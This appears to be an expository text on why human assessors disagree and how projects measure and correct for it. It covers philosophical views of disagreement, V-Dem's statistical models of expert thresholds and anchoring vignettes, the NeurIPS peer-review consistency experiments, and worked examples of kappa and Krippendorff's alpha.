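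Real cases are messier than the reviewer example. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked three climate scientists and three journalists to rate the credibility of 50 articles on climate and the environment, and collected 147 explanations of their ratings. The scientists tended to cite evidence and accuracy, while the journalists tended to cite the publication's reputation. All three journalists gave one BBC News article a 5, and one of them mentioned the BBC's brand. All three scientists gave it a 3. Their objections included the word "hothouse" in the headline, which suggested a runaway warming that can't happen on Earth.

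The apparent difference in how the two professions weight the criteria may come largely from a difference in evidence. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that journalists may rely on reputation because they don't know the science well enough to check the claims. In that case, a scientist might narrow the gap by explaining the problem with "hothouse" to them. On some articles, the two groups also seem to have had different ideas of the task. One scientist gave a short news report a 3 because it was neutral but offered "no insight", which journalists do not expect of such a report.

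### Two forecasters at 20 and 60 per cent

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that a government will fall within a year, and one says 20 per cent while the other says 60. Their disagreement poses a philosophical puzzle only if they have exactly the same evidence.

Many philosophers hold that at least one of them must then be irrational. This view is called Uniqueness, and Richard Feldman and Roger White are its best-known defenders. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, reject it, but they set out how its supporters usually reason:

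1. A body of evidence supports any given claim to one particular degree.
2. So only one degree of confidence in the claim fits that evidence.
3. A rational person has the degree of confidence that fits their evidence.
4. So two people with the same evidence and different degrees of confidence can't both be rational.

Someone can accept the first two premises and still apply the third loosely. Perhaps the evidence supports exactly 70 per cent, but nobody can be expected to work that out precisely, so any estimate close to it is acceptable. That would excuse two forecasters who said 65 and 70 per cent, but not two who said 20 and 60.

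Titelbaum and Kopec deny the first premise. They argue that, outside pure logic, evidence supports a claim only relative to a person's standards for interpreting it, and that more than one set of standards can be reasonable. This view is called *permissivism*. In its Bayesian version, the standards are prior probabilities, the probabilities a person starts from before taking the evidence into account.

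In this case both forecasters might know that one in seven of the country's governments has fallen in any given year, and that one in two of its minority governments has. The present government is a minority government, but minority governments have been rare, so the second figure rests on very few cases. The first forecaster starts from one in seven, or odds of 1 to 6. The second starts from one in two, or odds of 1 to 1. Then a scandal breaks, and both judge that such a scandal is 1.5 times as likely in a year when the government falls as in a year when it survives. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives

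first forecaster: 1.5 to 6, or 20 per cent

second forecaster: 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

The assessors interpret the scandal identically and disagree only because they had different starting points. A defender of Uniqueness would reply that, given how few minority governments there have been, there is one correct starting point, and at least one of the assessors had the wrong one.

Permissivism can reject absurd standards without rejecting all standards but one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never had a rotten one, yet begins his next visit two-thirds sure that the grapes are rotten. Suppes was confident that this was unreasonable, but admitted that he couldn't say which probability would be best. Titelbaum and Kopec accept both judgments.

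White objects that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence really allows both 20 and 60 per cent, the first forecaster might as well take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. A permissivist can answer that only 20 per cent is right by that forecaster's own standards, so taking the pill would be a bad idea. Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2014) also concludes that White's arguments fail. But the reply raises the question of why the forecaster should trust those standards rather than the colleague's. Forecasters can at least try both starting points on a hundred other governments and see which does better, which historians of a lost cult can't do.

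The most natural argument for permissivism is that intelligent people consider the same evidence carefully and still disagree. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* quotes Gideon Rosen, who called this "a fact of epistemic life". *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* describes several ways that supporters of Uniqueness can explain it. One person may have evidence that the other lacks. The evidence may support a single but imprecise attitude, such as "somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent", which covers both answers. Or one of them may have reasoned badly. The first explanation is plausible for experts, who draw on years of half-remembered cases and couldn't write them all down. It also means that organisers can almost never be sure that two forecasters have the same evidence, so they can seldom show from a gap between their forecasts alone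 that one of them has made a mistake.

Philosophers discuss how *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, should respond when they learn that they disagree. David Christensen's 2007 example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Before comparing answers, each would have said that if they disagreed, the other was as likely to be right. Having produced an answer yourself is no evidence that it is right, so each should now take both answers equally seriously. This is *conciliation*. On its simplest version, both forecasters would move to 40 per cent once they learned each other's answers.

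Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supported 20 per cent and the second forecaster misjudged it. Under conciliation, the first forecaster has to give up a correct assessment because of the second's error. Worse, two people who had both reasoned badly could become reasonable just by averaging their estimates. Kelly's early work defended *steadfastness*, the view that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their assessment. But both forecasters believe they are that person, so the advice is hard to use.

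If the forecasters have shared everything, the gap between them can legitimately remain only if permissivism is true and peers may stand firm. If Uniqueness is true, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and if conciliation is right, both should have moved. Projects don't have to settle this, but they should record ratings before assessors see one another's. Otherwise, two forecasters who have both moved to 40 per cent look the same as two who reached it independently, and nobody can recover the original disagreement from their answers.

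### Two historians and a high god

One question in the Database of Religious History is whether a supreme high god is present. For the Shang dynasty in ancient China, one historian might answer Yes and another No. Inscriptions on Shang oracle bones mention a power called Di, who could send rain. Historians have often taken Di for a high god, but Robert Eno argued in 1990 that the word may have referred to a group of powers.

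The historians may disagree about what the Shang believed, for example whether Di was one god or many. At most one of them is right, but both may be reasonable, since the inscriptions are short and often obscure. Or they might agree that the Shang saw Di as a single god, more powerful than the rest, and disagree only about whether the term "supreme high god" can apply to a god who didn't create the world.

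Philosophers have studied disagreements of this second sort mainly through examples about taste. Ann thinks liquorice is tasty and Ben thinks it isn't. Three claims all look true, but they can't all be:

- Ann and Ben contradict each other.
- If two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.
- Neither Ann nor Ben is wrong.

If Ann only means "tasty to me", she and Ben do not contradict each other, but then it is hard to see why they are arguing. Max Kölbel, who popularized the term *faultless disagreement* in 2004, gives up the second claim and holds that Ann's belief can be true from her perspective and Ben's from his. Critics reply that this also removes the disagreement, because Ann can accept that liquorice is not tasty from Ben's perspective without changing her mind.

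Vague words raise the same puzzle. A competent speaker can call a borderline case "tall" or decline to, and neither choice seems wrong. Timothy Williamson, however, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, so there is an exact height at which people become tall. If he is right, one of the two historians is wrong about Di. But neither could have found this out, no matter how careful they were, so neither is at fault and the disagreement is still legitimate. A project therefore doesn't need to settle which theory of vagueness is right.

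An editor needs to know whether a dispute is about the Shang or about the words. David Chalmers proposed a good test in 2011, which is to forbid the disputed term and see whether any disagreement remains. An editor could ask both historians to describe Di without using "high god" or "supreme". If the descriptions match, the question needs a clearer definition, or the database should record both answers with the definitions behind them. If one historian describes a single god and the other a group of ancestors, a definition won't help, and they should discuss the inscriptions.

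### Sorting real disagreements by cause

Kutlu and colleagues' study of search results shows how much of this sorting is possible in practice. They compared crowd judgments with those of assessors at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Researchers use the NIST judgments as an answer key for testing search engines. The study collected five crowd judgments for each of 4,991 pages, and the majority agreed with NIST about 80 per cent of the time.

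They then examined 200 of the pages on which the majority and NIST disagreed. Two of them first judged each page without knowing anyone else's judgment. Afterwards they looked at the existing judgments and recorded whether they agreed or disagreed with NIST, strongly or slightly. They chose "strongly" when the page contained clear evidence for their own answer, and "slightly" when they preferred one answer but thought the other was reasonable too.

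| Kutlu and colleagues' verdict | Pages |
|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with NIST | 69 |
| Slightly agreed with NIST | 34 |
| Slightly disagreed with NIST | 46 |
| Strongly disagreed with NIST | 51 |

They found both answers reasonable on 80 of the 200 pages. They also considered 43 of NIST's judgments, which served as the answer key, to be plain errors. In another 40 cases, they thought NIST's assessor had a different idea of relevance, usually a different threshold. For instance, the assessor had rejected a page with the first four lines of the theme song from *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, apparently because the topic asked for the lyrics and the page didn't have all of them.

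The crowd workers did no better. Of their 1,000 individual judgments on these pages, Kutlu and colleagues attributed 37 per cent to error and only 6 per cent to subjective differences. Some workers hadn't tried, and pasted in sentences from a different page.

The practical test is to ask someone who has already formed a view whether the opposite answer is also defensible. The result depends on that person's judgment, and the two judges here discussed their verdicts until they agreed on one. The copied sentences helped much more with some answers than with others, because a worker who thinks a page is relevant can point to the relevant part, but no sentence proves that a page is irrelevant. Historians who answer No to the question about a high god will have the same difficulty.

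Schaekermann and colleagues let the people who disagreed do the sorting. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm to help them. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and had an official definition. Workers first answered alone. The organisers then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, and after two rounds of written discussion each worker privately chose one of the two original answers or a third option, "irresolvable". Workers also chose from six possible reasons for the disagreement:

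- other people may define the term differently
- context is missing
- the text contains evidence for both answers
- the text contains details that are easy to miss
- the case needs more expertise
- the answer depends on personal taste

A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same original answer. Three of the reasons people gave for disagreeing were associated with lower odds of resolution. Other things being equal, when everyone in a group blamed differing definitions, the odds were about a quarter of those when nobody did. The odds were also about a quarter as high for evidence on both sides, and about a ninth as high for personal taste. Missing context did not noticeably reduce the odds.

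This fits the table of six reasons fairly well, since disagreements about definitions and taste are the ones that should remain after an honest discussion. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, when they already knew whether they had agreed, and a group that had failed to agree had an obvious motive to attribute the disagreement to taste. The sarcasm cases were also no harder to resolve overall than the ones with an official definition, although they should have been harder if discussion could not settle subjective questions.

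The private "irresolvable" option is still worth copying. Without it, a worker who is tired of arguing can only give in or hold out, and either choice looks like an opinion about the text. For country C, the platform could offer this option and also ask each assessor whether a competent colleague could defend the opposite rating. Assessors 1, 2 and 3 might reply that a 1 makes sense for anyone who counts killings by a certain militia, in which case the platform should find out whether the question covers those killings. If they reply that nobody who follows the news could give C a 1, someone should ask assessors 4 and 5 which sources they used.

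## How assessors use the same scale differently

A platform with five assessors can ask two of them about their sources, but V-Dem, which covers 182 countries with the help of thousands of experts, can't question everyone whose grade looks odd. It can still learn from the pattern of the grades. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, plotted individual experts' grades for political killings in Russia from 1900 to 2015. The experts did not all agree in any year, yet all except one thought the killings had been more systematic under Stalin than under the tsars or in late communism. Most of them evidently had much the same view of the history but used the scale differently.

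Assessors probably use the same scale differently because they have different *thresholds*, the points on an underlying scale at which they move from one grade to the next. One expert might go from "mostly respected" to "somewhat respected" at the third killing in a year, and another at the tenth. Survey researchers call this *differential item functioning*, where "item" means the survey question and not the country.

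Experience is one source of such differences. Someone who studies a country with many political killings may call a given number of them "occasional", while a specialist on a calmer country calls the same number "frequent". V-Dem's experts also come from all over the world. In the working-paper version of *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (2017), Marquardt and Pemstein counted 164 countries of birth among the 1,048 people who had rated political killings.

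Different thresholds can also hide disagreement. If five experts all give a country a 3, the strictest may think the situation there is considerably better than the most lenient does.

### From what an assessor sees to a grade

V-Dem's statistical model, which Pemstein and colleagues describe, treats freedom from political killings as a continuous quantity that nobody can observe directly. It divides grading into three steps.

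1. In a given year, the country has some true level of freedom from political killings, *z*.
2. The assessor perceives this level with an error, so the perceived level is *z* plus the error. The errors average out to zero, but their typical size, σ, varies from one assessor to another. A reliable assessor has a small σ.
3. The assessor compares the perceived level with their own thresholds and gives the corresponding grade. Five grades require four thresholds.

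The probability that an assessor gives a particular grade is then

P(grade) = *F*((*U* − *z*)/σ) − *F*((*L* − *z*)/σ)

where

- *L* is the assessor's lower threshold for that grade, the point where the grade begins
- *U* is the upper threshold, where the next grade begins
- *z* is the true level for that country and year
- σ is the typical size of that assessor's errors
- *F*(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its centre, so *F*(0) is 0.5 and *F*(−1) is about 0.16.

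The first term is the chance that the perceived level falls below *U*, and the second is the chance that it falls below *L*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance that it falls between *L* and *U*. The first term is 1 for the top grade, which has no upper threshold, and the second term is 0 for the bottom grade, which has no lower threshold.

The scale for *z* has no natural unit. Roughly speaking, 0 is the average across all countries and years, and 1 is one standard deviation better than that. For a set of simulations, Marquardt and Pemstein placed a typical assessor's thresholds at −0.88, −0.31, 0.14 and 0.83, which they worked out from how often real experts gave each grade. Suppose an assessor has these thresholds and a σ of 0.5, and the country's true level is 1. The chance of a 4 is

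1 − *F*((0.83 − 1)/0.5) = 1 − *F*(−0.34) = 0.63.

The table compares this assessor with two others. The strict assessor's thresholds are all half a point higher. The erratic assessor has typical thresholds but makes errors four times as large.

| Assessor | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | under 1% | under 1% | 4% | 32% | 63% |
| Strict | under 1% | 5% | 18% | 51% | 25% |
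| Erratic | 17% | 8% | 8% | 13% | 53% |

All three assessors are rating the same country. The strict assessor will most likely give it a 3. The erratic one gives it a 4 slightly more than half the time, but a 0 about one time in six. A project can correct for strictness because it is predictable, but it can only give an erratic assessor's grades less weight.

The true levels, the thresholds and the sizes of the errors are not known in advance, so the model estimates them together by finding values that make the experts' actual grades likely. An assessor whose grades rise and fall with those of colleagues rating the same country gets a small σ, even if the grades are always one grade lower. If an assessor's grades vary in ways that no one else's ratings reflect, σ is large and the assessor has little influence on the result.

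This assumes that the average expert is right once thresholds are accounted for, so an expert who knows about killings the others have never heard of will look unreliable.

On many questions, experts have given several northern European countries the same high grade for every year since the Second World War. If each year counted as a separate test, these experts would seem extraordinarily reliable, but they probably made one judgment about the whole period. (V-Dem's website lets them click and drag a grade across many years.) V-Dem therefore treats any stretch of time in which no expert changes their grade as a single observation.

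### Telling a strict assessor from a bad country

The thresholds and the true level appear in the formula only as the differences *U* − *z* and *L* − *z*. Suppose the people who rate a certain country rate nothing else. If the country were half a point better and all its assessors were half a point stricter, every probability would be the same. So more ratings of that country by the same people would show whether it had improved since 1950, but not whether it was better than its neighbour.

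V-Dem therefore needs experts whose ratings connect countries. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several more countries for a single year, usually 2012. If a specialist on Norway and a specialist on Cambodia both rate Cambodia, the difference between their grades is evidence about their thresholds, which helps to put the two countries on the same scale. In the data that Marquardt and Pemstein used, the typical country shared experts with 22 others, but 11 per cent of countries shared experts with five or fewer, and about 4 per cent with none. Few experts can rate more than a handful of countries, and many are reluctant to rate any country but their own.

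The Norway specialist might also grade Cambodia differently because they know less about it, rather than because their thresholds differ. An *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented case that every assessor can rate, avoids this problem. V-Dem's vignettes name no country or year, so assessors need no special knowledge and all have the same evidence. For example, a vignette about political killings might describe a year in which police kill two opposition organisers and the government then dismisses the officers responsible. An assessor who gives this a 2 is stricter than one who gives it a 3.

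V-Dem has used vignettes in every round of its survey since 2016. It tries to write each one close to the boundary between two grades, where experts' ratings reveal the most about their thresholds. This does not always work, and V-Dem replaces vignettes over time when experts can't agree even on which of two is worse. Assessors can skip the vignettes, although response rates have often been close to 80 per cent among returning experts.

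The same method has shown that thresholds depend on the period an expert has in mind. V-Dem's specialists on the years before 1900 also rated 1900 to 1920, which its twentieth-century specialists had also rated. Many of the pre-1900 specialists gave the same country higher grades for the same years than the twentieth-century specialists did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were worse before 1900, which would make 1910 look fairly good to someone who had just been rating 1810. V-Dem now shifts the starting estimates for the early period by the average difference between the two groups. It also asks new experts, who mainly rate recent years, to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 so that they have the whole period in mind. This seems to work, since their grades for recent years are closer to those of the long-standing experts than earlier recruits' grades were.

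Where there are few connections between countries, the model has to rely on assumptions. It assumes that an assessor's thresholds are close to those of other people who rate the same country, and that the thresholds within each country are fairly close to the world average. Its estimates also start from the average of the raw grades, weighted by each expert's stated confidence, and move away from that average only where the data justify a change.

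The more usual starting point is the world average, but using it made the Netherlands' estimate fall in 2013 and 2014, just when all the experts gave the country the top grade. Starting from the raw grades solved this problem, but it also means that the published estimate will probably still be too low for a country with few connections to others and unusually strict assessors, a weakness Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge.

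### Correcting the five assessors

If the platform in the invented example raises all of assessor 4's and assessor 5's grades by one, to allow for their strictness, it gets this:

| Item | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 | Assessor 4 | Assessor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The disagreement about A, B and D is gone, but the platform could just as well have removed it by lowering the grades of assessors 1, 2 and 3, so that everyone agreed on 3, 2 and 0. The ratings show that assessors 4 and 5 are stricter than the others, but the platform would need vignettes or shared countries to find out which group uses the scale as assessors elsewhere do.

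Adding one to a grade is also cruder than V-Dem's method, because a 4 from assessor 4 would become a 5, which isn't on the scale. V-Dem's model moves the thresholds instead of the grades, so a 4 from a strict assessor remains a 4 but is stronger evidence that the country is doing well than a 4 from a lenient one.

On C, correcting for strictness reduces the gap from three grades to two and raises the average from 2.8 to 3.2. Strictness therefore explains only a third of the gap. An agreement coefficient calculated from the original ratings would not separate this third from the rest. V-Dem's model can only treat the remaining two grades as error, so it would produce lower reliability estimates for some of the five assessors and a more uncertain estimate for C.

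This is reasonable if somebody misjudged C. It is misleading if assessors 4 and 5 count the killings by a militia and the others don't, because both groups may be reporting accurately on two different things. The same problem arises with the president who personally orders two murders, because the model has only one scale for both the number of killings and the leaders' part in them. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model largely assumes away systematic differences other than thresholds, and they are considering ways to let one assessor have different thresholds for different countries.

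### Whether the correction improves the results

Nobody knows the true levels of political killings, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested their models on simulated data. They treated the average of the real experts' grades as the truth, kept the real pattern of who had rated which country, and generated new grades from simulated experts. They did this for 21 situations, which differed in how much the experts' reliability varied and in how their thresholds differed. For each situation, they measured how far the estimates from the plain average and from six models were from the truth. The most complex of these models works much like V-Dem's.

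When the simulated experts had the same thresholds and were equally reliable, the models did about as well as the plain average. As the experts became more different, the models that allowed for this became clearly better. In the harshest situations, about 18 per cent of the simulated experts gave higher grades when things got worse, and models that estimated each expert's reliability still did much better than those that treated all experts as equally reliable. However, when some experts were extremely strict and others extremely lenient across the whole scale, a model with a single strictness figure for each expert did better than a more detailed one with separate thresholds for each grade.

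A simulation like this favours models whose assumptions match how the data were generated. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, therefore varied how they turned true values into grades. The average did about as well as the better models when the experts' errors were small, but worse when they were large. The median, which some researchers recommend as a simple remedy, did poorly in most conditions.

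So correcting for thresholds seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. Whether it makes much difference depends on how much real experts' thresholds differ.

de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, found that on one question they are close together. They used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place the parties of their own country on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The data covered 434 parties in 48 countries in Europe, the Americas, Israel and Australia. Every expert also received descriptions of three invented parties:

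- Party A wants the government to redistribute wealth and protect jobs, and would pay for it with steeply progressive taxes.
- Party B wants small government, privatisation and low taxes.
- Party C wants welfare policies within a market economy.

The correct order from left to right is A, C, B, and only 8 of the 735 experts got it wrong. De la Cerda and colleagues left these out, along with experts who had answered too few questions, and analysed the other 666. Their model is simpler than V-Dem's:

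placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

An expert with a positive shift places every party too far to the right, and one with a stretch above 1 exaggerates the distances between parties.

Experts on North America placed parties slightly too far to the left (an average shift of −0.14), and experts on Latin America placed them slightly too far to the right (0.09), on a scale where the parties' positions have a standard deviation of 0.81. Israeli experts somewhat exaggerated the differences between parties (a stretch of 1.17), and Australian experts slightly understated them (0.95). Correcting for these differences did not change the results much. The corrected positions correlated at 0.992 with the plain averages, and the largest change for any party was about a tenth of the whole scale. The Democrats in the United States, for example, moved slightly to the right.

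Individual experts differed more than the regions did. Their estimated shifts ran from −0.89 to 0.80, so the most extreme experts misplaced parties by about a standard deviation. Presumably these shifts mostly cancel out when several experts rate the same party, and less so when only one or two do.

Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019), in *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about expert ratings of elections. They studied the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, whose 49 questions cover eleven aspects of an election. Experts say how far they agree with statements such as "The election authorities were impartial." Castanho Silva and Littvay found that experts on different parts of the world would give different answers about equally good elections on all eleven aspects, even after they had used vignettes to correct the ratings. When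 asked whether anyone had cast fraudulent votes, for example, experts on African countries would give answers 0.42 standard deviations lower than other experts would about the same election.

De la Cerda and colleagues measured how far the correction moved the parties, while Castanho Silva and Littvay tested whether the regions' answers were equivalent. Small differences can be enough to fail such a test, but a difference of 0.42 standard deviations is not small. The subject probably matters too. Taxes and privatisation mean much the same thing in Lima and in Copenhagen, but whether an official counts as impartial depends on what people expect of officials.

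Castanho Silva and Littvay also point out that experts in different regions may interpret the vignettes differently. If so, using vignettes only moves the problem from the rating scale to the vignettes. Recruiting more experts would not solve it either, because an error that everyone in a region shares doesn't cancel out.

### Queasy, Breezy and the ten likeliest events

In *The wisdom of collective grading and the effects of epistemic and semantic diversity*, Lyon and Morreau (2017) question whether different thresholds are as harmful as this suggests. They start with an example in which different thresholds do cause harm.

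Two experts, Mr Queasy and Ms Breezy, assess two threats, *x* and *y*. Each expert estimates the probability of each threat but reports only a grade: "good chance", "toss-up" or "unlikely". Queasy is easily alarmed and calls anything above 0.35 a "good chance". Breezy uses that grade only for probabilities of at least 0.6, and calls anything that is 0.38 or less "unlikely". The combined grade is the midpoint of the two, so a "good chance" and an "unlikely" combine to make a "toss-up".

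| Threat | Queasy | Breezy | Combined grade | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.36, good chance | 0.61, good chance | good chance | 0.485 |
| *y* | 0.62, good chance | 0.37, unlikely | toss-up | 0.495 |

The grades rank *x* above *y*, but the average probability of *y* is higher. Any other method that treats Queasy and Breezy as equals should also put *y* first, because the higher estimate for *y* exceeds the higher estimate for *x*, and the same is true of the lower estimates. Their thresholds are plausible, since Lyon and Morreau adapted them from a 1986 study of what people mean by such expressions.

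This panel violates soundness, a condition Morreau proposed in 2016. A rule for combining grades is *sound* if it ranks *x* above *y* only when combining the assessors' underlying estimates would also rank *x* above *y*. Morreau showed that when a project knows too little about its assessors' thresholds, no rule can be sound and also meet the counterparts of Arrow's conditions for a voting rule.

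Lyon and Morreau give an example in which the same rule is sound because the experts share thresholds. Both experts use "good chance" for probabilities above 0.8, "toss-up" for those between 0.4 and 0.6, and "unlikely" for those up to 0.2. Suppose *x* gets one "good chance" and one "toss-up". Its average probability is above 0.6, since one estimate is above 0.8 and the other above 0.4. If the combined grade of *y* is "toss-up", its average is at most 0.6, whichever pair of grades produced it.

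But this works only because the grades have gaps between them, and no grade covers a probability of 0.7. Coarse grades lose information even when everybody understands them in the same way. Suppose both experts divide the scale into equal thirds. If one puts *x* at 0.70 and the other at 0.35, *x* gets a "good chance" and a "toss-up". If both put *y* at 0.65, *y* gets two "toss-ups" and ranks below *x*, even though its average probability is 0.65 and *x*'s is only 0.525.

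Lyon and Morreau consider soundness too strict a requirement, because a panel that sometimes misorders a close pair may still do its job well. To find out how well, they simulated a panel picking the 10 most probable of 100 events. Each member estimated every event's probability with a typical error of 10 percentage points and converted the estimate into a grade. The panel took the median grade for each event and chose the 10 events with the highest medians, breaking ties at random. Its score was the share of the true top 10 that it picked.

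They compared three kinds of panel:

- In a *symmetric consensus*, everyone divides the scale evenly. With five grades, the top grade means 80 to 100 per cent, the next one 60 to 80, and so on.
- With *random interpretations*, each member has their own thresholds, which the computer draws at random.
- In a *random consensus*, everyone has the same thresholds, but the computer draws those at random.

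The random consensus did worst overall. The symmetric consensus and random interpretations did about equally well, although assessors in the random-interpretations panel could mean almost anything by their grades. Random interpretations did best with three grades. The symmetric consensus did worst with two, because its only threshold was at 50 per cent. About half of the events were above that, so the panel was choosing its 10 from around 50 candidates with the same grade.

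Lyon and Morreau don't claim to have a full explanation, but they suggest that a panel whose members use different thresholds makes more distinctions as a whole. Suppose one event has a probability of 85 per cent and another 95 per cent. If everyone's top grade starts at 80, both events get the top grade from everyone. If half of the members start it at 90, the second event still gets the top grade from everyone, but the first gets it from only half. A random consensus lacks this variety, and sometimes all its thresholds are at the bottom of the scale, where they don't help pick out the likeliest events.

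The result held with larger errors and different panel sizes. When most events were very likely, all three panels did about equally badly. When Lyon and Morreau took the probabilities and the size of the errors from a real forecasting experiment, the symmetric consensus always did at least as well as random interpretations. So different thresholds often do little harm, but they are only sometimes better than a good shared scale. The more useful lesson for training is that if a committee discusses what "excellent" means until everyone agrees on a poor definition, it may do worse than it would have without the discussion.

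The simulation differs greatly from V-Dem's situation. The simulated assessors were unbiased and equally skilled, and the computer drew their thresholds independently, so strict and lenient members tended to balance out. Experts who share a region's expectations would not. The panel also only had to find the top 10, whereas V-Dem publishes a level for every country, so it matters whether a 3 means a few isolated killings or something worse.

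Most importantly, every member of the simulated panel graded all 100 events, so a strict member was strict about every event and had little effect on the ranking. On an open platform, or in V-Dem, different people rate different items, so a strict assessor lowers the scores of only the items they rate. In the invented example, all five assessors put country A one grade above country B. But if only assessors 4 and 5 had rated A, and only assessors 1, 2 and 3 had rated B, both countries would have received only 3s.

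## Measuring how much assessors disagree

In the invented example, all five assessors put country A one grade above country B, but they don't all choose the same grades. Assessor 1 gives A a 4 and B a 3, while assessor 4 gives A a 3 and B a 2.

*Agreement* means that assessors give the same item the same rating. *Reliability* means that they put the items in the same order, with similar gaps, even if one assessor always rates lower than another. Some writers use "reliability" for both. *When Experts Disagree* (2018), a study of expert surveys about political parties, points out that one can measure agreement on a single item, but can measure reliability only if the same people rate several.

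*Accuracy* means the ratings are right, and checking them requires an answer key. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that choose papers by counting references. The committees would always agree but choose badly.

### Two committees for the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the 2014 NeurIPS conference, one of the main conferences in machine learning. They picked about a tenth of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two independent committees. For the 166 papers that went through the whole process, the decisions were:

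| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. Here the two committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74 per cent. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that each accepted about 26 per cent of papers at random would have agreed on 61 per cent of them.

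*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two committees this is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33, a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 203 disagreements, or 23 per cent, and a kappa of 0.34. Reviewing had apparently not become less consistent since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. The 23 per cent slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 27 per cent.

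Such experiments are expensive, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers in each year from 2017 to 2025. This is probably a little low, since the same method gave 22 per cent for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the true figure, excluding withdrawals, was 27 per cent.

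Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is very high. The 2021 committees also chose papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights". One chose 29 of the 882 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They still agreed on 834 papers, or 94.6 per cent, because there were 831 that neither had highlighted. Chance alone would have produced 94.1 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.08. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* calls this the "kappa paradox" and advises people planning a study to balance the categories where they can.

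Which measure to use depends on the question. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* treats agreement as an absolute measure and reliability as a relative one. A patient who wonders whether a second doctor would give the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure, and percent agreement is fine for that. A conference that wants to know whether its committees can pick out the best few papers should look at kappa, which measures reliability. In this case, the committees could barely do so.

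None of this shows whether either committee was right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the accepted papers' scores with their citation counts and found practically no correlation (0.05). They did find a correlation for rejected papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the scores seem to have been more useful for identifying weak papers than for ranking good ones.

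### Calculating alpha for the five assessors

Kappa is for two assessors who sort the same items into categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of assessors, allows for missing ratings and can handle categories, grades or numbers, so it suits open platforms better. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

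For numbers, the disagreement between two ratings is the square of the difference between them. This version is called interval alpha, and for the invented example it goes as follows:

1. On country A, the five assessors form ten pairs. Six pairs differ by one grade and four don't differ, so the average squared difference is 0.6. The same is true of B and D.
2. On C, six pairs differ by three grades, which gives 6 × 9 / 10 = 5.4.
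3. The average over the four countries is 1.8. This is the observed disagreement.
4. Now put all 20 ratings together and compare every pair, whichever countries they belong to. The average squared difference is 4.08. This is the expected disagreement.
5. Alpha is 1 − 1.8/4.08 = 0.56.

If the platform raises the grades of assessors 4 and 5 by one to correct for their strictness, the observed disagreement falls to 0.6 and the expected disagreement to 3.07, and alpha rises to 0.80.

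By a common convention, an alpha between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate" agreement, one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial" and anything higher is "near-perfect". The correction raises the panel's alpha to just above 0.8, but emphasizing the "near-perfect" label would be misleading with only four countries. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) has an example in which alpha is 0.743 but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.459 to 1, which covers all three labels.

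The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from differences between the items. In the original table, the estimated variance is 1.45 between countries and 0.90 among the ratings of one country, so the intraclass correlation is 1.45/2.35 = 0.62. This is close to alpha because, as *krippendorffsalpha* explains, interval alpha fits the same statistical model. Another version of the intraclass correlation first removes each assessor's average strictness, so it measures reliability instead of agreement.

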